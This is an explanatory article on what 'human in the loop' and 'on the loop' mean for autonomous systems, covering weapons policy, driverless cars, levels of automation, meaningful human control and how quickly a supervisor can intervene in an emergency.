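# Humans in the loop and on the loop: who can intervene when an autonomous system meets an emergency

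## Control loops and the origin of the three terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for a time without instructions from a person. Examples include driverless taxis, aircraft autopilots and programs that book travel. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers use three phrases to describe the role people have in relation to such systems. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person has contributed, for example by approving the action. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by default and a person outside the process can stop, change or override what it does. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene while the system is acting. The difference matters most in an emergency, when something happens that the system's designers did not foresee and there may be only seconds to act.

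The loop in all three phrases is a control loop, the cycle by which a machine keeps some quantity near a target. A household thermostat is about the simplest example. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the sensor measures 18, the controller subtracts the measurement from the setting to get an error of 2 degrees. Because the error is positive, it switches the boiler on. The room warms, the sensor measures again, and the controller switches the boiler off when the error reaches zero. Engineers draw this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting as a circle because the effect of each action shows up in the next measurement.

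An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a set altitude runs the same loop many times a second. It reads the altitude from the aircraft's sensors, compares it with the altitude the pilot entered, and moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. Real autopilots combine several of these loops, with a slower one for altitude that sets the target for a faster one for pitch.

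A person can stand in several places around that circle. A pilot who flies by hand is part of it, because she reads the altimeter, decides what to do, and moves the controls. If the autopilot instead worked out each change of altitude and waited for her to press a button, she would be in the loop, because it would stay open until she acted. In ordinary cruise, the autopilot closes the loop without her. She is then on the loop, watching the instruments and able to disconnect the autopilot with a button under her thumb. She also chose the altitude, but setting a target before departure does not enable anyone to stop the machine in flight.

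Each position has a drawback. A boiler that lit only when somebody pressed a button would have a human in the loop, but the house would be cold whenever nobody was home to press it.

### Undersea robots and the ten levels

In supervisory control, a computer closes the loop and a person oversees the computer. Some of the early research on it concerned undersea robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed how people operate distant submersibles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could go. Nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do varied work on the seabed alone, and an operator who steered every movement from the surface had to cope with murky pictures and delayed signals. The compromise was to let a computer control the machine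 for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitored it from a distance and occasionally stepped in to reprogram it or drive it directly.

Signal delay can make a remotely steered arm unstable, because the operator keeps correcting for a position the arm has already left. If the fast control loop runs on the machine itself, delay only slows the supervisor down.

An experimental manipulator at the same laboratory had a human on the loop, though it was not called that. The operator stored a string of commands, for instance to unscrew a nut from a bolt and drop it in a box, and then started the job with one button. While the arm worked, the operator could take control by pulling on the control stick, or press a stop button that froze everything until further notice. When the operator took over, the arm in the operator's hand and the arm doing the work were in different positions,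 so the designers had to add a transition stage to reconcile them.

The 1978 report is better known for its table of levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people at the time commonly thought of a system as either automated or not, and Sheridan and Verplank responded with a range of levels. Most writers now use the short wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), paraphrased below.

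| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
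| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

Levels 2 to 5 correspond roughly to a human in the loop, and level 6 to a human on the loop. From level 7 upward, the person learns of an action afterwards or not at all, and so appears to be out of the loop, but only for that action. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, found that the title of the original three-page table limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied them to whole missions. A submersible that reports each grip of its claw only after making it operates at level 7 for that grip, yet its operator may have ample time to halt it before the next one.

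Two of Johnson and colleagues' other complaints bear directly on who can intervene. The first concerns the order of the levels. If a computer filters the options it gathers and the person has no other way to learn what they are, the person's choice may count for little, even though gathering options seems to give the computer less power than selecting one. The same applies to a person who approves a request when the machine supplies all the information behind it. The second concerns level 6, which Sheridan and Verplank originally described as informing the human in time to stop the action. That wording implies that a person watches while the computer works and has some means of stopping it, but Johnson and colleagues found no stop function among the elements of the table. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

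In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues partly fixed this by separating four kinds of function (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and allowing each its own level of automation. A collision alarm that only sounds a warning is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, but leaves deciding and acting to the driver. A single number for the whole system can therefore hide who controls the action, which is what one most wants to know.

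By then supervisory control had long been in use outside the laboratory. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". That description also fits many people who are on the loop today, and it suggests why people with the power to intervene may not be ready to use it.

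### The weapons debate of 2012

The phrases became prominent in an argument about weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a treaty to ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. It sorted robotic weapons into three groups. In-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command; on-the-loop weapons do so under the supervision of an operator who can override them; out-of-the-loop weapons do so without human input or interaction. The report introduced the division as one that people already made often.

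The ban that Human Rights Watch proposed covered all out-of-the-loop weapons and some on-the-loop ones. The organisation counted a weapon as fully autonomous if nobody could intervene, or if a human was nominally on the loop but supervision was too limited to make a difference. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but agreed that an override would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

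In the same month, the US Department of Defense (2012) issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. Its central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), uses the same phrase.

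The 2023 text's definitions are close to the loop terms but don't use them. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention. *Operator-supervised* autonomous weapons are a subset whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This condition is stricter than the everyday idea of an override, since a stop button that works only after such damage would not meet it.

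The directive does not require a human in the loop. Autonomous weapons can be approved if senior officials review them before formal development and again before fielding, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons with a human on the loop are exempt from the senior review, including those that strike incoming materiel to defend bases and crewed vessels against sudden or massed attack. The likely reason is that an operator who had to approve every shot at a salvo of missiles would probably approve too late. Human judgment also need not come at the moment of firing, because a commander can exercise it earlier by deciding when, where and for what purpose to switch the weapon on.

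Under the directive, a weapon must end an engagement or obtain further operator input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its operators intended. The department's AI principles, which the 2023 edition incorporates, also require designers to provide ways to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. These provisions concern the ability to stop a weapon and do not require operator approval before each use of force.

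Even close readers have confused the two. In an April 2013 briefing paper, Human Rights Watch (2013) carefully matched its own terms to the directive's and noted that the department's "autonomous" category included weapons under human supervision. Yet its news release the next day (Human Rights Watch, 2013) described the directive as requiring, for the time being, a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force.

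The meaning of "appropriate" remains open. The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that the word is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and context. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision as a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association found that the new text was "remarkably similar" to the old one and still didn't explain the phrase.

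### One phrase, several meanings

Civilian policymakers adopted the vocabulary and altered it. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission before it proposed the EU AI Act, set out three forms of human oversight in its ethics guidelines. A human in the loop could intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop could intervene while the system was being designed and monitor it in operation. A human in command oversaw the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decided when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. Under these definitions, a person who helped with the design and now monitors the system is on the loop, whether or not they can stop it. The power to withdraw a system later is valuable, but it does not help a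 passenger during an emergency.

Military specialists don't use the terms consistently either. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, written for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) gave the human *in* the loop complete control to start or stop the automation, and the human *on* the loop control only over its planning. By their definition, a supervisor with a stop button is in the loop, whereas Human Rights Watch counts the same supervisor as on the loop.

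*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm, and in weapons, the person who authorises consequential actions. Machine learning added a further sense, in which people provide feedback or labels that help train a model. They can do this without any power over what the model does next. Researchers on human performance also use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing, even though the controls still work.

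Because of these differences, two companies could both promise a human on the loop when one means an employee who can halt the machine and the other means an employee who reads its logs.

### Driving levels and systems that serve the public

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation in road vehicles into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2 to 4 differ in who must respond when the software fails. At level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and respond at once, with or without a warning. At level 3 the software also monitors the road, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when it issues a request. At level 4 the software must bring the vehicle to a safe state, such as parked off the road, and no person has to respond.

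The SAE levels define who has a duty to act, but they don't determine who has the power to intervene. A taxi can be level 4 whether or not it has a stop button in the cabin or a remote employee with authority to halt it. Its designers and their regulators decide separately whether anyone can intervene.

That decision matters most when other people bear the consequences. A system counts here as serving the public, whoever owns it, if its failures fall on people who did not choose it or cannot easily avoid it, as in transport, power supply or emergency services. A private taxi fleet qualifies because nearby cyclists never agreed to ride beside it. A thermostat in one house does not, but software that switched a million boilers or heat pumps at once might, since a fault could strain a shared supply.

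Designers deciding whether every such system should have a human on the loop can fairly easily specify a formal power to interrupt. It is harder to determine whether the person who holds that power could recognise an emergency in time, and would then achieve a better outcome than the machine could by putting itself in a safe state.

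## How to tell in, on and out of the loop apart

A simple way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the system produces nothing, the person is in the loop. If the system carries on but she could have stopped it or changed what it did, she is on the loop. If it carries on and nobody could have intervened, people are out of the loop.

The test is a plain-language version of the definitions that Baum and Laux (2026) proposed in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* to end confusion over the terms. They argue that "in" and "on" describe only where a person stands, and that what matters is what her action causes.

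### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, which has to open before anything can pass. They compare the person on the loop to a switch, which can divert what is already on its way but doesn't make anything wait.

Both definitions apply to one particular decision process. A person is in the loop if no run of the process can produce an output that takes effect without her contribution. She is on the loop if every run produces such an output when nobody outside the process steps in, and in at least one possible run she prevents, modifies or overrides that output or the process itself.

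Suppose a gas company has software that looks for leaks and can close a valve on a main. In one version, the software recommends closing the valve and waits for an engineer to approve. In another, it warns her that the valve will close in sixty seconds unless she cancels. Both versions may give her the same screen, the same readings and a single button. If she is away from her desk, the gas keeps flowing in the approval version, which is dangerous if the leak is real. In the veto version the valve closes, and a few thousand homes lose their heating if the alarm was false.

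These two versions are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, one step apart like any other adjacent levels. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind at this step, because if she doesn't respond, the action is blocked under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. Giving her more or less influence does not turn one rule into the other. A veto window of an hour gives the engineer far more influence than a window of a minute, but the valve still closes if she never responds.

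Which role is safer depends on the system. Requiring human approval before each action suits a system that does no harm by standing still, but is a poor choice for one that must act quickly to prevent harm.

When the engineer on the loop cancels a closure, she is as necessary to that outcome as an approver would have been, so the two roles can look identical to an observer. They differ in the runs she leaves alone, where the output is the same as it would have been without her. Baum and Laux do not think that a person who watches without intervening is idle, because she would have caught a faulty output.

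### Watching live, reviewing afterwards, setting limits beforehand

Baum and Laux recognise three forms of on-the-loop oversight: synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. At the gas company, an engineer who watches the console and can cancel a closure exercises synchronous oversight. A colleague who reviews the week's closures every Monday and adjusts the leak threshold exercises asynchronous oversight. A manager who sets a rule in advance that the software must never cut off a hospital, and revises the rule with experience, exercises anticipatory oversight.

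Every design decision limits what a machine will do later, so anticipatory oversight needs a test that separates it from ordinary design. Baum and Laux count setting limits as oversight only if the person sets them for a particular use of a system already in service, and can observe how the system behaves and change the limits. If nobody can revisit a choice, they count it as design.

Only someone watching live can change a decision while the system is making it. The Monday reviewer arrives after the valve has closed, and the manager's rule helps only if it already covers the case. A reviewer can still count as synchronous if there is a delay. If a company holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them after someone has looked through the batch, Baum and Laux classify the reviewer as synchronous "with latency", because she can stop a decision before it takes effect.

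Of the three, only the person watching live can help once an emergency is under way. Limits set beforehand may still have made the emergency milder. A speed cap on a delivery robot, for example, works whether or not anyone is paying attention, and it works faster than any supervisor could.

Calling all three "on the loop" allows a company to claim a human on the loop for a system that nobody can stop today, so the phrase used alone here means only the person watching live. Others have named the remaining roles. King's Centre for Military Ethics' *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for British defence staff, uses "after the loop" for a human who reviews an operation once it is over and "over the loop" for one who has strategic oversight but little fine control.

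### Hard cases

Suppose an official has to click "approve" on hundreds of machine-made decisions a day and has never clicked anything else. By the causal test she is in the loop, however little thought she gives each decision, because none takes effect until she clicks. Baum and Laux accept this result, but add that requiring her click does not make her an overseer, and that a person on the loop who is paying attention may protect people better.

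Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, would classify the same official differently. They borrow from the theory of computation the idea of a machine that can pause and put a question to an outside source, called an oracle. In their version the oracle is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different sets of possible results, and stopping does not count as a result.

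A person who can only say "proceed" or "halt" never gets a real question, and Chiodo and colleagues call her role trivial monitoring. In endpoint action, she gets one real question at the end, and the machine outputs her answer. In involved interaction, she may get any number of real questions along the way. For example, a driver's role is trivial monitoring if a route planner offers her one route to accept or reject, endpoint action if it offers her several to choose from, and involved interaction if it works out the whole trip with her.

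Chiodo and colleagues equate trivial monitoring with a human on the loop who can only stop the process. The approving official is therefore on the loop in their scheme but in the loop in Baum and Laux's. The schemes differ because Baum and Laux ask whether anything happens without the official, while Chiodo and colleagues ask how far she can shape what happens.

For emergencies, the causal test seems the better guide, because stopping the system is often what somebody wants, and Chiodo and colleagues grant that this is a crucial safety role. But their scheme identifies a weakness that the causal test misses. A supervisor who can only halt a car is not much use to passengers when it has stopped on a railway crossing.

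A veto window can also be too short to use. The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, or C-RAM, detects and tracks incoming rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre shells at them. DiNapoli (2026) explains in *The End of the Loop* that an operator typically has only a small window to certify the target, and that the system can also run without an operator. He quotes a former operator who thought this role was reaching the limits of human reaction. If the weapon waits for approval, the operator is in the loop, and a slow response lets the mortar round land. If it fires unless the operator objects, the operator is on the loop, but only when there is time to object.

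Baum and Laux do not count a driver as meaningfully overseeing a car's automatic emergency braking, because the braking happens too fast to correct in real time. By the same reasoning, people are out of the loop when the time they have to veto an action is shorter than human reaction time.

Slightly longer windows are a bigger problem for the causal test. The definition of "on the loop" requires only *some* possible run in which the person intervenes, so the test excludes an operator who can't possibly intervene in time but includes one who would manage it once in a hundred attempts.

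It can also be unclear when the window opens. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel, able to brake or steer at any moment. Chiodo and colleagues, citing the accident investigation, report that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before. The warning came too late to leave a usable window, and only someone who was watching the road and noticed the pedestrian unaided could have used the more than five seconds that followed detection. By the causal test, the employee was on the loop for the whole drive.

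A single car can also put one person in several roles, so whether a human is in the loop depends on the function. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that requires confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route around traffic unless somebody overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The person in the driver's seat is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. She is out of the loop during emergency braking, but she has some anticipatory control over it if she can adjust the brakes' sensitivity before setting off.

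Some machines work alone and ask a person for help only when they get stuck. Neither definition fits the whole process, because most runs need nobody but some stall without the helper. One can deal with this by splitting the process in two. The helper is in the loop for the cases in which the machine waits for her. In the rest, she is on the loop if she has a way to stop the machine and out of the loop if she doesn't. Driverless taxis that call remote staff for advice work this way, and being able to answer a taxi's question doesn't mean that staff can interrupt the taxi when it hasn't asked for help.

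### Which loop?

Whether a person is in or out of the loop can depend on which part of a process the loop covers, so people can agree on how a machine works and still disagree about its label. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates a course to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but out of it if it covers only the choice of course to the target.

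DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if we count steering and the decision to turn the system on as part of the process, but on the loop if we count only the control of speed and distance.

Baum and Laux's definitions leave the choice of process open but make it explicit, since nobody can apply them without first naming a process. In an emergency, the sensible choice is the process still running when somebody notices that something is wrong. Suppose the pilot realises, a few seconds after releasing the missile, that the aircraft on the radar is an airliner. The pilot had to approve the launch and did, but the launch is over. On Providence's description of the missile, nobody is on the loop for the rest of the flight.

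Roles can also change during an operation, as the King's Centre's card warns. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* reports that Britain's armed forces minister argued that there "must be a human in the loop" but also insisted on being able to "take the human out of the loop when required". The Lieber Institute calls this a contradiction. The two statements could describe different modes of one system, but then the first would no longer guarantee a human in the loop.

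### Reassurance without control

The writer in Providence had lost count of the panels at which US defence officials reassured audiences that policy always requires a human in the loop. Policy has never required one, except that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Several critics think the main problem with the phrase is the comfort it evidently gives people.

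Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) describes "on the loop" as a term that policymakers adopted to move people further from the machine, when "in the loop" had meant someone who could halt it. As an example of a person who made a difference, it gives Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer who received false alarms of a nuclear attack in 1983 and concluded that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, but today's automated systems act in milliseconds, according to Carnegie Council.

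The speed objection is a good one. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* makes the related argument that late human overrides become less reliable in a crisis, because information is incomplete and decisions cannot wait. But the Petrov story is not quite about a person on the loop. By Carnegie Council's own account, his job was to alert the leadership if the data supported it, which put him in the loop. If he had done nothing, no alert would have gone up from him. Someone on the loop, with a veto over an automatic alert, would have had to act in time to stop it. That position is harder, and it supports the objection better than Petrov's does.

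Other items on Carnegie Council's list seem too broad. It argues, correctly, that no one person can understand all of a system's sensors, data and code, or usefully interact with code while it is running, but the same is true of many machines that people manage to stop. Petrov needed to know what the software was bad at, but he did not have to read it. DiNapoli answers a similar worry, about machines that process more data than people can, by remarking that a conductor does not have to play every instrument in the orchestra.

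Carnegie Council's remaining complaints are that people in the role get bored, networks lag, skills fade, and the job tends to go to a narrow group of experts who may not represent the people affected. These are faults in how organisations fill the role, and good design could reduce at least some of them.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop talking about the loop altogether, partly because it is hard to say which loop is meant. He also objects that the phrase sets no standard for what the person does, so it makes no difference whether she is "awake or asleep at the switch", and that it draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the machine.

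His example of this last problem is the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy's investigators mainly blamed complacency, overconfidence and poor compliance with procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship had enough people in the loop, but control of the steering had accidentally passed from one station to another, and the crew became confused about who had it.

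DiNapoli's final objection, which the Providence article shares, is that the loop metaphor starts from the machine's task and then finds a place for the person. The Providence article would start from the human task and ask where a machine could help. DiNapoli would treat the people and the machine as one system and ask how far the people control it.

The causal test meets some of this criticism. It replaces a vague phrase with a question that an engineer can settle by examining the system, and it shows when someone has promised a human in the loop without naming a process. But it does not exclude a sleeping operator, because an unconscious person can still be a switch in the causal sense. Baum and Laux knew this and kept a separate term, *human overseer*, for somebody who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously, is in a position to intervene, and can thereby substantially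 reduce risks. They admit that nobody has settled how much reduction counts as substantial.

A person's causal role is distinct from the independence of her judgment. An operator who watches warehouse robots through cameras can form her own view of what is going wrong. A doctor who has worked for years with an alarm system in intensive care may have learned to see danger the way the system represents it, and she will draw on that even when she overrides the system. Both are on the loop, but in an emergency that the machine has failed to recognise, the warehouse operator is probably more useful because she is less likely to miss the same thing.

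### Meaningful human control

Critics of the loop usually propose *meaningful human control* in its place. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the international talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces its spread from there to automated driving and robotic surgery. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots still wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). In November 2026 a UN weapons conference gave experts two more years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

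States have not agreed on what the phrase means. DiNapoli compares four earlier definitions with his own, and they differ on whether anyone must be able to intervene.

| Proposed by | Must someone be able to intervene? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Yes, by rapidly suspending or aborting the attack | Full awareness of the target area; time to deliberate |
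| Center for a New American Security, 2015 | No | Informed, conscious decisions; enough information to judge lawfulness; tested weapons and trained operators |
| Article 36, 2016 | Yes, in good time | Predictable and transparent technology; accurate information; accountability |
| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2017 | Yes, under human supervision | Predictability; limits on tasks, targets, place and duration; an operator who understands the system |
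| DiNapoli, 2026 | No | A human can understand and shape the system's outcomes |

DiNapoli does not require intervention for meaningful human control because he considers that requirement too narrow and in conflict with what armies already do. At least 30 nations use defensive weapons with some autonomy. He thinks people can exert control when they design and test a system, operate it, and supervise it, and that less control at one stage calls for more at another. By this reasoning, a C-RAM in fully automatic mode can be under meaningful human control because it acts on engineers' judgment about what counts as a threat.

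Relying on extra testing instead of a stop button works well in situations that the engineers anticipated. It works worst in an emergency they did not foresee, because extra testing cannot make up for a missing stop button when nobody thought to test for the fault. The Red Cross is similarly unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while a weapon selects and attacks targets.

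Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin by arguing that being in the loop is not enough. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. She may also be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

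They propose two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on them, and would still respond correctly if those reasons or facts were different. The second part matters because a system can do well on familiar cases without tracking the right thing. Their example is an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

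The *tracing* condition is met when any outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who is responsible for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because of an earlier decision to drink.

Neither condition requires a switch. The reasons that a system tracks may belong to designers, legislators or others further back, rather than to its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a system under meaningful human control could still pursue bad goals. They mainly want to secure responsibility. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, likewise says the concept is meant to avoid situations in which no moral agent is responsible, and finds its current use ambiguous. Calvert adds that engineers still lack explicit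 guidance on how to apply the concept to safety-critical systems.

A driverless taxi might satisfy both philosophical conditions even if nobody can stop it, provided that it reliably responds to what matters on the road and its makers answer for what it does. Another taxi might fail them even though a remote employee has a working stop button, if its software mistakes pedestrians for shadows and the employee is watching forty other cars. Neither the causal test nor the philosophical conditions can establish by themselves whether a person with a stop button would press it in time.

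## What a person needs in order to intervene in time

A supervisor needs more than a working stop button in an emergency. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that to do this reliably, a person needs the power to change the outcome, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

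### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person has *causal power* if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. With a factory robot, this may require a stop button or manual controls. With software that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking may be enough. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a pseudo-option. A working button that would halt an entire production line is a real option, even if she has good reasons not to press it.

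*Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about her situation to act well. She needs some idea of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which controls she has and what each would do. Her knowledge can have gaps, as long as she recognises the danger and knows an action that would reduce it.

*Self-control* means that a person can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep, a seizure or boredom can take this away. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering, Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective. They do count reflexes as real decisions, such as when somebody slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot would injure a worker.

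The last condition, *fitting intentions*, is that the person wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests their due weight. A supervisor whose bonus depends on punctual trips may hesitate to stop a taxi even when she has the power and knowledge she needs.

On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so a supervisor who had no working control, or no way of knowing about the danger, was not responsible for failing to prevent it, whatever her job description said. People seem to feel this too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The findings concern how responsible people felt, so they don't show whether having a meaningful choice makes anyone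 better at preventing crashes.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. They note that time pressure can undermine several conditions at once. A few seconds' warning, for instance, may not give a person time to understand what is wrong.

### The time condition

For an intervention to succeed, the following has to hold:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + latency in both directions < time left before harm

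The time a person needs and the time left are both counted from the moment the danger becomes visible. Latency is the delay before a distant person sees an event, plus the delay before her command reaches the machine. It is practically zero for someone sitting in the vehicle. The machine also needs time to respond, so for a car the time left runs out at the last moment when braking or steering would still help, some way before impact.

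Suppose a remote supervisor can brake a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The video takes 0.25 seconds to reach her, she needs 1.5 seconds to notice the hazard, understand it, decide and press the button, and her command takes another 0.25 seconds to reach the car. In those 2 seconds, the car covers about 28 metres at full speed. If it then brakes firmly on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres more to stop. She therefore can't stop the car before it reaches anything that appears less than about 42 metres ahead.

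A driver in the car with the same reaction time would need about 35 metres to stop, so latency accounts for 7 of the remote supervisor's 42 metres. Attention can matter more. If the supervisor takes 3 seconds to react instead of 1.5 because she was looking at another screen, the car travels about 49 metres before the brakes come on.

Suppose a driverless taxi has stalled in a narrow street with an ambulance behind it. Half a second of latency is irrelevant, because someone has to learn that the ambulance is there, work out why the taxi won't move, and find a way to get it out of the road, which could take minutes. The harm grows with each minute, so a late intervention is still useful. A stop button doesn't help because the taxi has already stopped. The supervisor is likely to lack either knowledge of the ambulance or the power to move the taxi.

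In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial plants and aircraft. If an operator can leave a process alone for several minutes while she works out what is happening, she can shut it down by hand. If she has less time, she may gain some by using responses she has practised until they need no thought. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process.

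### Watching a machine that is usually right

Bainbridge's main point was that automation makes people's remaining work harder. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates everything she can and leaves the operator the tasks she doesn't know how to automate. These usually include watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, for the finding that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities by eye, so automatic alarms have to do it. But someone still has to notice when the alarms fail, and an operator who has watched them work for months will probably miss the failure.

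Taking over is also harder for somebody who has only been watching. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills decline without practice, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. She also doesn't know the plant's current state well. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand might arrive in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no such time to prepare, and the process usually needs unusual handling when the alarm sounds.

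Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a leak or a sticking valve keeps the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, and the operator then faces a serious problem that seems sudden. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

As a result, people who have been supervising automation are slower or worse at taking over when it fails. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*, using "out of the loop" in its human-performance sense rather than its causal one.

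Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was happening and what was likely to come next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept while the program was working. They thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from actively working through the problem to passively processing information. If they are right, better displays will solve only part of the problem, because a passive supervisor can have all the facts in front of her without taking them in. The experiment measured decisions in a laboratory task, however, so we can't use it to estimate how many seconds a taxi supervisor would lose.

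*Automation complacency*, the tendency to check a machine less when it is usually right, also makes it harder to intervene in time. Sterz and colleagues point out that this tendency is rational, since people have other things to attend to. When nothing bad happens for a while, it can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A supervisor has almost no reason to watch a car that makes a serious mistake once a year, though she would stay alert if it made one every hour. Improving a machine can therefore make its supervisor less useful in the failures that remain. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

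Sterz and colleagues describe research on human oversight as mixed, with examples of operators who caught a machine's errors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) responds to Bainbridge's paper by criticising engineers who treat the variability of human performance only as a liability to eliminate or control. It calls that variability "an indispensable asset" without which few of the usual engineering solutions would work. Someone who always followed the procedure would be little help in an emergency the procedure did not cover.

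### How long drivers take to resume control

Driving researchers have measured much of the time a person needs to intervene. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from a request by the car, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the studies' 520 averages for different conditions was 2.72 seconds.

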